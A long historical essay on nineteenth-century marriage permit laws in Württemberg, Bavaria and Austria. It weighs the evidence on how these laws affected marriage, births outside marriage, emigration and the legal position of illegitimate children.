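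Knodel concluded from census data that the laws had reduced marriage but had been far less effective at limiting births. His main reason was that illegitimacy declined as the laws disappeared. Many people whom the laws kept single had evidently been having children anyway, and once they could marry, their later children were legitimate.

Lipp's figures show the same contrast. In 1850 the illegitimacy ratio was 12.9 percent in Württemberg and 6 percent in West Prussia, where people were free to marry. Marriage rates were also much higher in the states without restrictions. Within four years of the 1871 repeal, the illegitimacy ratio fell from 18 to 8 percent in Württemberg and from 25 to 11 percent in some regions of southern Germany.

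The 1850 comparison is weaker evidence than the fall after 1871, because West Prussia and Württemberg differed in much more than their marriage laws. German History in Documents and Images puts the ratio for all of Germany at 10 to 12 percent in 1870–71 and about 8 to 10 percent five years later. The national ratio thus fell by about two percentage points, partly because of Württemberg's own fall of about ten.

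Lipp reports a rapid fall in Bavaria too, although Bavaria required a marriage certificate until 1916. The Bavarian law of April 1868 had already ended the communities' veto over wage earners' marriages, and that change probably mattered more to poor couples than the remaining certificate requirement.

More births to married couples would also have lowered the share of births outside marriage, but they can't explain much of the fall in Württemberg. Suppose a district had 100 births a year, 18 of them outside marriage. If those 18 births continued, births to married couples would have to rise from 82 to 207 for the share to fall to 8 percent. No marriage boom could do that in four years, so the number of births outside marriage must have fallen sharply. The total number of births need not have fallen, though, if couples who had been having children outside marriage married and went on having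 them.

Guinnane and Ogilvie point out two limitations of Knodel's study. He relied on published figures for whole states, so Württemberg counts as a single case that averages large towns with small villages. His comparison also measures only the laws' effect just before repeal. Württemberg had been relaxing its rules since 1862, and from 1864 liberal ministers pressed local officials to apply them less strictly, so Knodel's method would probably understate the permit's effect in the 1850s.

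### Wildberg, Ebhausen and Auingen after repeal

Guinnane and Ogilvie could look more closely because they studied single communities. Besides Wildberg and Ebhausen, they studied Auingen, a farming and linen-weaving village about 80 kilometres away. They reconstructed whole families by linking each person's entries in the parish registers of baptisms, marriages and burials, which go back to the sixteenth century. They used tax registers, property inventories and lists of inhabitants to distinguish people with the same name. Church officials had also reported the population almost every year, so Guinnane and Ogilvie could calculate births and marriages per head. Most studies of this kind lack the population figures to do this.

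The researchers measured the effect of repeal mainly with simple yearly counts of weddings and births, which include everyone in the registers, even people whose families they could not reconstruct.

Weddings surged in all three places after the permit ended, then fell back to about their earlier level. Guinnane and Ogilvie infer that many people had been waiting to marry. Once they had married, the number of weddings again depended on how many new couples felt ready to set up house. Births also rose in the 1870s but soon subsided. The illegitimacy ratio immediately fell by about half and stayed lower for the rest of the century.

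Repeal may have had a lasting effect on marriage, even though the number of weddings returned to its old level. Between 1850 and 1900 Wildberg shrank from 1,800 people to 1,300 and Ebhausen from 1,600 to 1,200, so the same number of weddings meant a higher marriage rate.

Repeal was one of several changes around 1871 that could have led to more weddings. The war with France ended that year, so soldiers came home and could marry. Württemberg had abolished its guilds in 1864, and workers could now move freely within Germany.

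The ages of the brides and grooms help distinguish between these explanations. Lipp reports that the average age at marriage rose sharply throughout Württemberg in 1871 and 1872, as couples who had waited more than twenty years married. Many were 40 or 50 and already had several children. Guinnane and Ogilvie also found more older brides and grooms at first. Returning soldiers and young workers with better prospects would have lowered the average age, so the end of the permit explains the pattern better than peace or prosperity does.

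The surge in weddings overstates how many births the permit had been preventing, because some of the brides were too old to have more children. The exact timing of the surge is also uncertain. Guinnane and Ogilvie plot averages over several years, which make a sudden rise look gradual, and some couples had probably married under the milder rules of the 1860s.

Auingen reacted less than the other two places. Guinnane and Ogilvie suggest that its council may have enforced the rules differently, that people who could not marry there may have had opportunities elsewhere, or that the local economy may have developed differently after repeal.

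In their figures for women who died aged 50 or older between 1875 and 1899, 98 percent of those in Auingen had married, compared with 80 percent in Ebhausen and 70 percent in Wildberg. About 90 percent was normal in western Europe. These women had all reached marriageable age while the permit was required. Either Auingen had let nearly everyone marry or the women who could not marry had left, so few people there would have been waiting for the law to change.

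The 1833 law cannot be the only reason so many women in Wildberg stayed single. The share who had ever married had already fallen from 94 percent of those who died in 1650–74 to 79 percent of those who died in 1775–99. Older local controls and poverty may have contributed.

### Later weddings and earlier births

The permit may have delayed some marriages as well as preventing others. In one Württemberg village that Lipp describes, servants and the daughters of day labourers and craftsmen married at about 29, while women from the richest farming families married at 25. Most day labourers and small craftsmen married at 30 or 31. Lipp attributes the delay to the proof of means, which forced poorer couples to save for longer.

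Poor couples would have needed savings even without the restrictions, though. In the wine-growing village of Feuerbach, where people had been marrying later even before the law of 1833, Müller found that ages at marriage began to fall only after the restrictions ended in the 1870s. After 1880 wage earners could marry earlier, while men from higher social groups married later. The law may have held wage earners back, since Württemberg had not accepted a steady wage as sufficient means. But Feuerbach was also becoming an industrial town, and more regular work could have allowed wage earners to marry earlier.

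Guinnane and Ogilvie do not attribute the later fall in marriage ages to repeal, because the fall came too long after repeal in the communities they studied. Average ages in these years are also hard to interpret. In Ebhausen, women marrying for the first time were on average 25.7 years old in 1825–49, 28.9 in 1850–74 and 28.0 in 1875–99. The 1850–74 average includes women who finally married when the permit ended, so repeal helped to raise it.

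Müller also found that illegitimate births and conceptions before marriage rose dramatically in Feuerbach, and that the total birth rate began to fall only among couples who married after 1880. She concludes that the restrictions failed to reduce the birth rate. Her findings show that the laws did not produce the decline in births that legislators had hoped for, but not whether the birth rate would have been even higher if everyone had been free to marry.

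Evidence from Stuttgart shows that later marriage did not always postpone childbearing. Müller and Schraut (2007), in *Geburtenplanung, soziale Ungleichheit und Geschlecht*, used registers covering more than 5,000 families. Lower-class women who married around 1830 or 1850 were on average 26.5 at marriage and 26.0 at their first birth. Those who married around 1860, 1870 or 1880 were on average 28.0 at marriage and 25.7 at their first birth. Upper-class women in this later group were on average 24.9 at marriage and 25.4 at their first birth.

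The lower-class women in the later group still had fewer children, an average of 5.4 instead of 7.1. Their births were further apart, about 33 months instead of 28, and they stopped having children at age 36.5 instead of 38.4. Müller and Schraut conclude that changes in the age at marriage did not explain the large changes in births in Stuttgart. Couples there had fewer children by spacing births and stopping earlier, which had little to do with whether a council had delayed their wedding.

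But Stuttgart is a poor guide to the rest of Württemberg. According to official reports that Guinnane and Ogilvie cite, authorities there prevented only 0.35 marriages for every 100 they allowed, while some rural districts prevented more than nine. The later group also combines couples who married before repeal with couples who married after it.

Müller and Schraut's figures on births also cover only women whose first marriage lasted through their childbearing years. They exclude women who stayed single and childless because they could not get a permit, who are the clearest examples of people whose births the law prevented. The Stuttgart figures are therefore good evidence that waiting to marry did not stop poor couples from having children, but they provide little evidence about people who never married.

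### The argument that the permits hardly mattered

Several historians have doubted that the permits affected people's behaviour much. Matz pointed to the low refusal rate, but Guinnane and Ogilvie reply that this rate leaves out couples who never applied.

The fall in illegitimacy after 1871 supports their reply. If officials stopped 8 percent of couples from marrying, those couples could account for only about 8 percent of births, even if they had as many children as married couples. Yet the illegitimacy ratio in Württemberg fell by ten points, about eight more than in Germany as a whole. Refused couples could explain that difference only if nearly all of them lived as though married, which is unlikely. The permit probably affected others too, such as couples who did not apply and couples who had children while they waited. The calculation is rough, and other changes around 1871 may account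 for part of the fall.

In an earlier study, Sylvia Schraut inferred from evidence in Esslingen that the legal obstacles to marriage had little effect. She may be right about Esslingen, but larger towns enforced the rules less strictly than villages did. In 1852 about two-thirds of Germans lived in places with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, like those Guinnane and Ogilvie studied.

The historian Josef Ehmer suggested that the restrictions may have been more effective at controlling the lower classes than at influencing marriages and births. This is plausible, but a council could do both, since the threat of refusing a permit would have given it little control over anyone's conduct if couples could easily marry anyway.

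Jürgen Schlumbohm argued more generally that early modern states, especially German-speaking ones, did not enforce most of their laws and that ordinary people did not obey them. Following the French philosopher Michel Foucault, he saw such laws mainly as displays of a ruler's authority. Guinnane and Ogilvie answer that behaviour changed quickly when Württemberg abolished the permit, which would not have happened if councils had been ignoring the law.

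Schlumbohm's argument also fits marriage permits less well than many other laws. A distant government may be unable to make villagers obey an order they dislike, but village councils themselves wanted the power to decide who could marry.

The evidence from repeal is much less informative about earlier centuries. Guinnane and Ogilvie argue that the strong reaction around 1870 suggests older local controls had also affected marriages and births. That is possible, but councils could have enforced a state law strictly in the 1850s and been more lenient a century earlier. Schlumbohm's doubts are therefore harder to dismiss for the earlier period.

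### How many births the permits prevented

Knodel concluded that the laws did much less to limit reproduction than to prevent marriage. Guinnane and Ogilvie emphasize that women who could not marry had far fewer children than married women. Both can be right, because married women in Württemberg had so many children. In the three communities, married women in their twenties had more than 500 births per 1,000 women a year, or more than one child every two years on average. Guinnane and Ogilvie think this was partly because mothers breastfed little, so they could become pregnant again sooner.

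A hypothetical example shows how much marriage could affect births. Over five years, 100 married women in their twenties would have 250 children at a rate of 500 births per 1,000 women a year. If the same women were all unmarried and had 50 births per 1,000 women a year, they would have 25. The rate of 50 is an assumption, not an estimate for Württemberg. On that assumption, keeping these women from marrying would prevent 225 births, or 90 percent.

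The council allows another 100 women to marry, and they have 250 children in the same five years. The district has 275 births in total, instead of the 500 it would have had if all 200 women had married. The law has reduced births by 45 percent but raised the illegitimacy ratio from zero to 9 percent. Anyone who looked only at the ratio might conclude that the law had merely produced illegitimate children.

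The result depends heavily on how many children the unmarried women have:

| Assumed births per 1,000 unmarried women a year | Births outside marriage in five years | All births in five years | Fall in births | Illegitimacy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 275 | 45% | 9% |
| 100 | 50 | 300 | 40% | 17% |
| 200 | 100 | 350 | 30% | 29% |
| 500 | 250 | 500 | None | 50% |

In the last row, couples without a permit live as though they were married, and the law prevents no births. Magdalene Schneider and Wendelin Raidt, who had two children while they waited about two years for permission, were close to this case. A maidservant who lived in her employer's house and had little chance to be alone with a man was probably closer to the first row.

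The example overstates the total effect because, in it, the council keeps half of the women from marrying. If the council stopped only eight in every 100, and those eight had children at the lowest rate in the table, births would fall by about 7 percent. If 25 in every 100 stayed single, including those who never applied, births would fall by 22.5 percent. So the permit could greatly reduce the number of children a refused woman had with only a modest effect on the population.

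Lipp reports that the number of marriages in Württemberg fell by only about 2 percent between 1833 and 1850, which also suggests a modest effect. But the permit law was in force in both years, and the number might have risen without it.

Delaying marriage could also prevent births. At 500 births per 1,000 women a year, a woman who marries at 29 instead of 25 has two fewer children, provided she has none before the wedding. That condition did not always hold. Lower-class women in Stuttgart were, on average, younger when they had their first child than when they married.

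Emigration makes any estimate less certain. Parish registers don't record the children couples had after leaving for America, so those children look like births that the permit prevented. The distinction made no difference to the village that might have had to support them, but it matters a lot for judging whether the law reduced births overall. The surge in weddings after 1870 also leaves out many of the people whom the permit had kept from marrying, because they had already emigrated. And since more men than women left, some of the women who remained may have stayed single for lack of a partner, not because a council had refused them.

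The women who could not marry may also have differed from those who could. Guinnane and Ogilvie calculated births within marriage from first marriages that lasted until the wife was at least 45. Poorer women might have had fewer children than the women in those marriages even if they had married, for example if their husbands died young or worked far from home. But some couples applied for a permit because the woman was already pregnant, as Schneider was, so the women whom councils refused may have been more fertile than average. It is not clear which of these differences mattered more.

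Even if births fell sharply among women who could not marry, the population did not necessarily grow more slowly than elsewhere. A larger share of people married in England than in Württemberg, but English married couples had fewer children. Guinnane and Ogilvie think the net effect on population growth may have been similar.

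## Why births outside marriage were common in some regions and rare in others

Marriage permits alone do not explain how many births took place outside marriage. Tyrol had some of the strictest permit rules but very few such births. The Gurk valley in Carinthia, the Austrian province next to Tyrol, had some of the highest figures in Europe, and they did not fall when the permit requirement ended there in 1868.

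| Place | Births outside marriage | When the permit ended |
|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | 20–25% in the mid-nineteenth century | The ratio fell rapidly |
| Württemberg | About 12% in the 1830s and 1840s, 16% in the late 1850s | The ratio fell by about half |
| Innichen, Tyrol | About 6% in the nineteenth century | Tyrol still required a permit in 1900 |
| Gurk valley, Carinthia | Rarely below 50% between 1870 and 1945 | The ratio did not fall, and reached 90% in the western parishes in the 1880s and 1890s |

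The illegitimacy ratios for Bavaria and Württemberg come from Guinnane and Ogilvie, the ratio for Innichen from Lanzinger, and those for the Gurk valley from Sumnall. Innichen is only one town, and illegitimacy varied within Tyrol, but Mantl describes the province's overall level as extraordinarily low by international standards.

### How much the permit can explain

In Württemberg the permit clearly mattered. The illegitimacy ratio rose to 16 percent in the late 1850s, after the government tightened the marriage rules in 1852. A fall in births to married couples could explain the whole rise only if it exceeded a quarter, so births outside marriage probably increased too. But even if repealing the permit caused the whole fall that followed, the permit can't explain the 8 percent that remained.

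Bavaria had more severe marriage controls and a higher ratio of births outside marriage, but its high illegitimacy predated its nineteenth-century marriage laws. Klüsener and Goldstein (2012), in *The Long-Standing Demographic East-West-Divide in Germany*, report particularly high levels in Bavaria and Saxony between 1700 and 1800. In the Saxon city of Leipzig, the share of births outside marriage rose from 3 percent in 1696–1700 to 14 percent in 1731–35, then stayed between 12 and 23 percent for a century. Clergy kept imperfect registers before 1700, so the rise may be exaggerated, but the later figures show that a place could have high illegitimacy without a nineteenth-century permit law.

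Illegitimacy also varied within Bavaria. Catholic areas in the south had very high levels, while some mainly Protestant areas in the north had rather low ones. Councils may have applied the law differently, or informal local controls may have held back marriages before 1800. But it seems more likely that the permit added to existing regional differences.

### Couples who lived as though they were married

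Guinnane and Ogilvie describe two ways in which a council's refusal to let a couple marry could lead to births outside marriage. The couple might form a "consensual union" and raise a family together, as they would have done if married. Or people shut out of marriage might stop following the rules of respectable family life, since good behaviour would not get them a household of their own, and a woman might then have children by several men.

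These two accounts imply different effects of repeal. Couples in lasting unions would marry, and their later children would be legitimate. Women whose children had different fathers would have no obvious husband, so the illegitimacy ratio would fall slowly or not at all.

Births outside marriage fell immediately in Württemberg. Guinnane and Ogilvie caution that this alone does not establish either account, but many of the couples who married then already had several children. This suggests that lasting unions were common, although some women married a man who was not the father of their earlier children.

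Eder and Halla (2017), in *Economic Origins of Cultural Norms*, followed children born outside marriage in Austria between 1900 and 1904. Five years after birth, only about 20 percent had become legitimate through their mother's marriage. Most of Austria had stopped requiring marriage permits a generation earlier, so either these parents were not living as couples or something other than the law kept them from marrying.

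### Farm servants and farm heirs

Eder and Halla argue that cattle farming kept many workers single. Cattle need feeding and milking every day, so farmers who kept them hired servants by the year. The servants lived in the farmhouse and received almost two-thirds of their pay in food and lodging, which left them little cash to set up a household. If they had children outside marriage, the farmer had a reason to tolerate it, because the children were a supply of cheap future workers.

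Grain farmers needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, so they hired day labourers for cash. These labourers were poor too and did craft work in the slack months, but they often lived in cottages, which gave them somewhere to live with a wife.

In 1900 nearly 80 percent of the children of Austrian farm servants were illegitimate, compared with 15.7 percent of the children of agricultural day labourers. Some of this gap arises because servants who married often left service to set up house. Eder and Halla largely avoid this problem by comparing 66 districts. Where servants made up one percentage point more of the population, the illegitimacy ratio was about 1.4 points higher. They compared districts within the same province, so the result cannot be explained by provinces repealing their marriage laws at different times.

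Crop farming did not always make marriage easier. Large German estates east of the river Elbe relied on seasonal workers, especially for sugar beet, who lived far from home in mass dormitories. Klüsener and Goldstein found that between 1872 and 1900, births outside marriage made up about 9 to 10 percent of all German births from December to June, when children conceived during the farming season were born, but only 7.5 to 8.5 percent from August to October. The seasonal swing was much larger in Mecklenburg-Schwerin and Prussian Saxony, which had many large estates, than in Bavaria.

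The seasonal workers on these estates had very different working conditions from Austrian dairy servants, but neither group had a home in which to start a family. The lack of a home probably mattered more than whether the farm produced milk or beet.

Inheritance rules could delay marriage even for farmers' children. In the Gurk valley one heir, usually a son, took over the whole farm and had to pay his brothers and sisters their share. He often had to postpone his own marriage, and his siblings might have to live with him until he could raise the money. Sumnall thinks these rules controlled access to marriage more than anything else did, and that illegitimacy rose as farm debts lengthened the wait. A child born before the wedding could even help a future farmer by showing that the couple could produce an heir.

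Undivided inheritance cannot be the whole explanation, because illegitimacy was not high in Innichen, where most families also left their property to one child. Nobody divided any of the 30 farms on the hillside above the town between 1700 and 1900. Families in Württemberg divided their land more often, yet the illegitimacy ratio there was at least twice as high as in Innichen. People married late in both Innichen and the Gurk valley, but only in Innichen did most of them also put off having children.

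### Shorter and Lee on the rise in illegitimacy

In the 1970s the historians Edward Shorter and W. R. Lee disagreed about why illegitimacy had risen so much, above all in Bavaria. Shorter thought sexual attitudes had changed among the poor, who were moving away from values the Church and local custom had once enforced. Lee looked for economic causes, including changes in farm wages. In Sumnall's summary of this second view, illegitimacy was a sign of courtship under strain. When a man could find work elsewhere, his neighbours had less power to make him marry a woman expecting his child.

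Both were trying to explain why illegitimacy rose across much of Europe after the Napoleonic Wars and fell sharply around the end of the century. Permits alone cannot explain this, since illegitimacy also rose in places where couples needed no permit.

The speed of the change in Württemberg is a problem for Shorter's account, because attitudes to sex can hardly have reversed in the four years after 1871. His account also suggests that illegitimacy should have been highest where people had escaped the old authorities, above all in towns. Yet according to figures that Shorter helped to publish, in 1900 unmarried women had a higher birth rate in the countryside than in towns in every region of eastern Germany, though in only a few regions of the west. The real rural rates were probably higher still, because some village women went to a town to give birth where nobody knew them.

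Attitudes may still have mattered. If couples had become less willing to wait until their wedding to have sex, a permit requirement that delayed weddings would have led to more illegitimate births than the same requirement a century earlier. This is hard to test because parish registers record births and weddings but not attitudes.

The evidence on Austrian farm servants favours an economic explanation, though new opportunities explain little about births outside marriage in the Gurk valley. Farmers there were slow to buy machines and remained deep in debt. They relied on large households of unmarried servants, an arrangement that was already common in the surrounding mountains in the eighteenth century.

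Laws about fathers may also have contributed. Under the French civil code, which applied in the Prussian Rhineland, a mother could not take legal steps to identify her child's father. The Prussian code of 1794 made the father compensate the mother and support the child, although the government withdrew some of these protections in 1854. Bavarian law entitled a child born outside marriage to the father's support and to the same inheritance as a legitimate child.

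Klüsener and Goldstein think these differences helped produce the regional pattern. Illegitimacy was low in the Rhineland and high in Bavaria and much of old Prussia. But the Rhineland also had fewer large estates, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the law. The law's likely effect is also not obvious, as the dispute over England's bastardy clauses showed.

### What priests and couples thought in the Gurk valley

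Sumnall used parish statistics, priests' reports to their bishop, memoirs, and interviews from 2007 and 2008 to find out how people in the Gurk valley regarded births outside marriage.

In 1891 the bishop asked the clergy of each deanery, or group of parishes, how to improve morals and end the practice of couples living together unmarried. The Gurk priests recommended stricter religious instruction, regular communion and reminders to farmers to keep order in their households. They hoped farmers would stop night-visiting, the custom of young men calling on young women after dark. Their most ambitious idea was to educate girls separately in convent schools.

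The next year, the priests discussed the sanctity of marriage. They cited a papal letter of 1788 about clandestine marriages, which couples had made without a priest. They wrote that such a marriage was valid even though the couple had shown disrespect to the Church. Sumnall concludes that the local clergy accepted some stable couples as effectively married. This is a reasonable reading, but the priests were discussing doctrine, and no record survives of what they told individual couples.

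The bishop's behaviour supports her reading. Although more than half of the children in the valley were illegitimate, the diocese never reprimanded the deanery or singled it out. In an interview, a priest told Sumnall about a devout and generous parishioner who had five illegitimate children. People did not think less of her, because they understood that she had never had the chance to marry.

Not every priest was so tolerant. One in the early twentieth century reportedly baptized every illegitimate baby Adam or Eva, to make a point about the missing father. Another refused to baptize such babies until his parishioners locked him in a cupboard in his rectory and he gave in. He soon emigrated to Brazil. Sumnall heard these stories long after the events, so some details may be exaggerated, but they still suggest that parishioners expected the Church to accept their children.

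Sumnall found that people saw some of these relationships as marriages without a ceremony, and others as stable unions between couples who were too poor to marry. Couples could marry after having children, once they had a farm or enough money. Weddings in Carinthia legitimized more existing children per couple than weddings anywhere else. Ending the marriage permit requirement made little difference to couples who were still waiting for a farm.

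The permit may still have helped create the custom. *The historical geography of illegitimacy in the Gurk Valley, Austria* (2011), a Cambridge thesis, describes the valley's long history of high illegitimacy as "partly produced" by restrictions on peasant marriage. If so, the fact that illegitimacy did not fall after 1868 shows only that the custom could continue without the law.

After Nazi Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the new government rescheduled farm debts and put unmarried mothers under close surveillance. Weddings increased most in the areas where illegitimacy had been highest, and the illegitimacy ratio in the Gurk deanery fell to about 30 percent for the first time. This fits Sumnall's view that debt had been an obstacle to marriage, but the surveillance also put pressure on unmarried mothers, and the war soon took many young men away. After 1941 the ratio rose again.

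### Why Tyrol had so few illegitimate births

Innichen had much in common with the Gurk valley, including mountain farms, undivided inheritance and a Catholic population. Between 1850 and 1899, women there first married at an average age of 31.5, and men at 34.5. In 1880, half of the women aged 51 to 60 in the surrounding district of Lienz were single. Yet Innichen usually had only one or two illegitimate births a year.

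Mantl notes that married women over 30 in Tyrol had very high birth rates, so many women who married late could evidently have had children earlier. Low fertility therefore does not explain why births outside marriage were rare there.

Lanzinger attributes the low ratio to the town's values. Its craftsmen belonged to guilds that cared about respectability, its citizens guarded their status, and most people had thoroughly absorbed Catholic teaching about sex, so the community could use the shame of an illegitimate birth to pressure people. Her explanation is plausible but may be circular, because the rarity of illegitimate births is itself one sign that people held these values.

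Working arrangements may also have mattered. Many trained craftsmen left Innichen, and unmarried brothers and sisters often stayed at home to work for their parents or the heir. In the Gurk valley, large farms brought together unmarried servants from different families. A single woman working for her brother probably had fewer chances to meet a partner than a servant on one of these farms, and more relatives watching her.

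The Catholic Church taught the same doctrine in both places, so religion could make this much difference only through how local people applied it. Local religious practice may also have mattered in Germany. In the early twentieth century, Protestant churches just west of the later border between East and West Germany recorded more than 70 communions a year for every 100 Protestants. Most of the east recorded 15 to 40, and illegitimacy there was about twice as high as in the west. Some of the causation could run the other way, since unmarried parents may have avoided churches that disapproved of them.

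These comparisons suggest that a permit rule raised illegitimacy where neighbours, employers and priests tolerated an alternative to marriage for refused couples. Where people had to wait or leave, as they mostly did in Innichen, the same kind of rule left many single but led to far fewer illegitimate births.

Württemberg does not fit the tolerance explanation neatly, because living together unmarried was a crime there. But the penalty could be light. Magdalene Schneider spent two days in jail, and she and Wendelin Raidt still went on to have a second child. The comparison covers only four places and has no independent measure of tolerance, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from tolerance and how much from housing, work or emigration.

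### Regional differences that lasted into the twenty-first century

Klüsener and Goldstein mapped the share of births outside marriage across German districts in 1878, 1937 and 2009. The areas that later became East Germany had higher shares in all three years, although in 1878 the share rose gradually from west to east, with no sharp border.

In the mid-nineteenth century, the average share of births outside marriage was about the same in western and eastern Germany. Klüsener and Goldstein believe that marriage restrictions, which most of the east did not have, had temporarily raised the share in the west. After the restrictions were repealed, the share fell in the west and stayed level in the east. By the late 1920s it was about 9 percent in the west and 18 percent in the east, and in 2009 it was 26.5 percent in the west and 58.1 percent in the east.

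Communist rule widened an existing difference between eastern and western Germany. In 1976 East Germany began to offer unmarried mothers a year's paid leave, and births outside marriage rose sharply. It did not extend the leave to married mothers until 1986. Old regional differences can persist partly because new policies reinforce them.

Klüsener and Goldstein also analysed all 667,464 births registered in Germany in 2009. The odds that a birth took place outside marriage were about 4.5 times higher in the east. After they adjusted for the mothers' age, religion and nationality, the number of children they already had, and several district characteristics, the odds were still 2.75 times higher.

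Some have suggested that the old marriage bans may have strengthened the stigma against unmarried mothers in the west. Bans probably didn't have this effect everywhere, because Bavaria had some of the harshest restrictions and some of the highest illegitimacy.

Austria's regional pattern has lasted too. Eder and Halla found that a district with an illegitimacy ratio ten percentage points higher than another's in 1900 had a ratio that was on average 5.6 points higher in 1972–2007, or 4.2 points higher if both were in the same province. Over the same period, agriculture's share of employment fell from about half to 5 percent. To test whether cattle farming had influenced births outside marriage, they used the steepness of the land, which hinders growing crops more than keeping animals. Districts where steep land had favoured cattle still had more births outside marriage. Steep districts may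 differ in other ways, such as their isolation, but a second test based on climate gave similar results.

The behaviour of immigrants to Austria and their descendants helps to show how such habits last. The historical illegitimacy ratio of the district where they live has very little connection with whether they have children outside marriage. The ratio in their family's country of origin predicts this much better. Eder and Halla conclude that attitudes pass mainly from parents to children, which would help to explain why births outside marriage remained so common in the Gurk valley after 1868.

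## Who bore the cost of refused marriages

Neighbours in the Gurk valley often forgave a birth outside marriage, but Austrian law still gave the child fewer rights than a child of married parents. When a council refused to let a couple marry, it avoided the risk of having to support a family later, but any children the couple had anyway bore much of the burden.

### What the children lost in law

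For a few years, Austria had treated most of these children equally. In 1783 Emperor Joseph II abolished the "stain of illegitimate birth", which had restricted access to public offices, guilds and universities. His civil code then gave the children of unmarried parents the same family rights as legitimate children. The government withdrew those family rights in 1791, the year after his death, largely because they included full inheritance.

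The civil code of 1811 promised that illegitimate birth would not hold anyone back in a career. But it excluded illegitimate children from the rights of family and kinship, as Irnstötter explains in *Zur Vermeidung der Illegitimität* (2023). They took their mother's surname and could inherit from her, though a maidservant usually had little to leave. They could not inherit from their father or from grandparents on either side unless they were named in a will.

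The father had to support the child, and the mother became responsible if he could not. Unmarried mothers in Austria had a stronger legal position than those in England after 1834, but many could not collect even small payments. The amount did not depend on the father's rank. The jurist Franz von Zeiller wrote in his commentary on the code that children born outside marriage were meant for manual service, a trade or the army, so they needed only an upbringing suited to that work.

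In places such as the Czech lands, the child also took its mother's settlement right. If she had moved away for work, the child might have a claim to relief only in a village where it had never lived.

In Austria, these disadvantages came from two sets of rules together. One could stop the parents from marrying, and the other penalized the child because they had not. A refused permit did not automatically lead to such disadvantages, since Bavaria let children of unmarried parents inherit like any others.

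Parents who married later could apply to have their children legitimated. Irnstötter counted 638 applications in Lower Austria, including Vienna, in 1845. About a quarter of the couples had married within a year of their first child's birth and nearly three-quarters within five years, but about a fifth had taken longer. In Vienna in 1886, only 12.7 percent of children born outside marriage became legitimate in this way, partly because so many died young.

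### Parents who registered their children as legitimate

Some unmarried parents told the priest that they were married. Baptismal registers were Austria's official record of births, so a child the priest recorded as legitimate had the rights of a legitimate child until someone proved otherwise. In October 1813 the government told clergy to stop taking parents and midwives at their word and check their claims against documents or witnesses.

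Irnstötter studied 22 cases from the first half of the century in which the authorities discovered a false entry. None of the couples said that officials had refused them a marriage permit, and only one mentioned its cost. Many could not marry because one partner had a living spouse, and Catholics could separate but not remarry. The cases show how much legitimate status mattered to parents, but not how often the permit requirement deprived children of it. They also leave out every couple whose false entry was never discovered.

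Johann Bremauer, an unemployed needle-maker from near Munich, and Juliane Seitemner were unmarried when their daughter Anna was born in 1825. They pretended to be Johann's brother and sister-in-law so that they could show the priest that couple's marriage certificate, but he didn't ask for it. Anna legally became the legitimate child of her uncle and aunt. The deception came out a few weeks later, when the police arrested Johann for stealing eleven billiard balls from coffee houses. The couple said they had heard that a marriage permit would cost more than they could pay. Officials were sceptical because Johann's brother had married only five years earlier and had probably needed the same Bavarian permission.

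Another couple from Bavaria, Augustin Köhsler and Katharina Boinger, claimed to have married in Moravia, which a Viennese priest could not easily check. The priest entered their son Alois as legitimate in 1825. Five years later Augustin got into a fight with the police, who looked into his family life, and officials recorded Alois as illegitimate and gave him his mother's surname. The parents obtained the foreign permissions they needed and married in 1833. Augustin died two years later, and Katharina had Alois legitimated in 1836. Officials in Vienna told her to apply in Bavaria for her daughter, who had been born there, and the girl's baptismal entry was apparently never changed.

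Rich parents could get round the inheritance rules without deception by making a will. Joseph Kühtreiber, a Viennese brickmaker who had separated from his wife, had 13 children with Elisabeth Gerstner. The parents left their children most of a fortune of more than 70,000 gulden. They also registered ten of them as the legitimate children of a merchant couple who did not exist. The false entries caused no trouble until 1847, when the three surviving children claimed compensation connected with Kühtreiber's house and had to prove that he was their father. They begged officials not to correct the registers, because the "stain" would then fall on their own children and grandchildren. The law allowed no exception, so the clergy had to amend the grandchildren's entries too.

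The penalties for parents were usually light. In 1848 a gardener and his partner, who had used the certificate from his earlier marriage, were sentenced to a day's arrest with fasting. A higher court reduced this to a reprimand. Before that, some judges had treated false registration as fraud.

Authorities sometimes openly weighed the child's interests and still refused a marriage. Langer-Ostrawsky and Lanzinger describe Johann Muthsam, a baker with his own house, who wanted to marry his late wife's cousin, Maria Hengstberger. He needed an exemption because they were related by marriage. Maria was pregnant when the bishop of St. Pölten refused it in 1822, calling illegitimate birth "a far lesser evil" than the damage such a marriage would do to public morals. The couple lived together for three decades and had at least three children, while the baptismal registers described Maria as his servant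 or lodger. They married in 1854, when their eldest child was about thirty.

### Why men left and women stayed

Guinnane and Ogilvie think that more men than women left the three Württemberg communities when they could not marry because the sexes had different prospects, both if they stayed single at home and if they left. A man without a farm or a guild mastership had little reason to stay, and he could look for work in another town or overseas.

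Single women had fewer opportunities elsewhere, and for a long time they had some work at home. The woollen industry employed about three-quarters of Wildberg's unmarried women and widows as spinners, though the weavers' guild regulated their earnings. This may help explain why so many stayed in the eighteenth century, but it explains less after 1800, when the industry was declining and women who stayed had even less to live on.

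Births usually outnumbered deaths in the three communities by enough to indicate steady emigration. Guinnane and Ogilvie argue that marriage controls, together with the shortage of farms and masterships, encouraged mass emigration from Württemberg. They do not estimate what share was due to the permits. Such an estimate would be hard to make because parish registers do not record why people left, and a landless weaver's son had a reason to go whether or not the council would let him marry.

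Kiebingen paid Antonia Wittel's fare to America to avoid possibly years of poor relief. Her case does not show how common such payments were. Emigration is also hard to count purely as a loss for the couple, since they could marry in America, but they had to give up their home to do it.

A maidservant who stayed and had a child could lose both her job and her lodging, because servants normally had to be single and live in their employer's house. If she kept the job, she had to pay someone else to look after the baby.

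In 1806 Klara Wenzlin, a servant in Vienna who earned 40 gulden a year, was paying a foster mother 12 gulden a month to care for her daughter. This was more than three times her wages, and she could not keep it up even with help from the child's father, Peter Welker. She asked the city's foundling home to take the baby, but it accepted only illegitimate children, and the baby's baptismal entry described her as legitimate. Wenzlin had to have the entry corrected before her daughter could qualify.

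She and Welker married in June 1807. No later trace of the girl survives, and she had probably died by then.

### Deaths among children born outside marriage

In the German-speaking Habsburg lands in the later nineteenth century, a third of babies born outside marriage died before their first birthday, compared with 24 percent of those born within it. At the lower rate, about 90 more of every 1,000 babies born outside marriage would have reached the age of one. Children in foundling homes had an even higher death rate.

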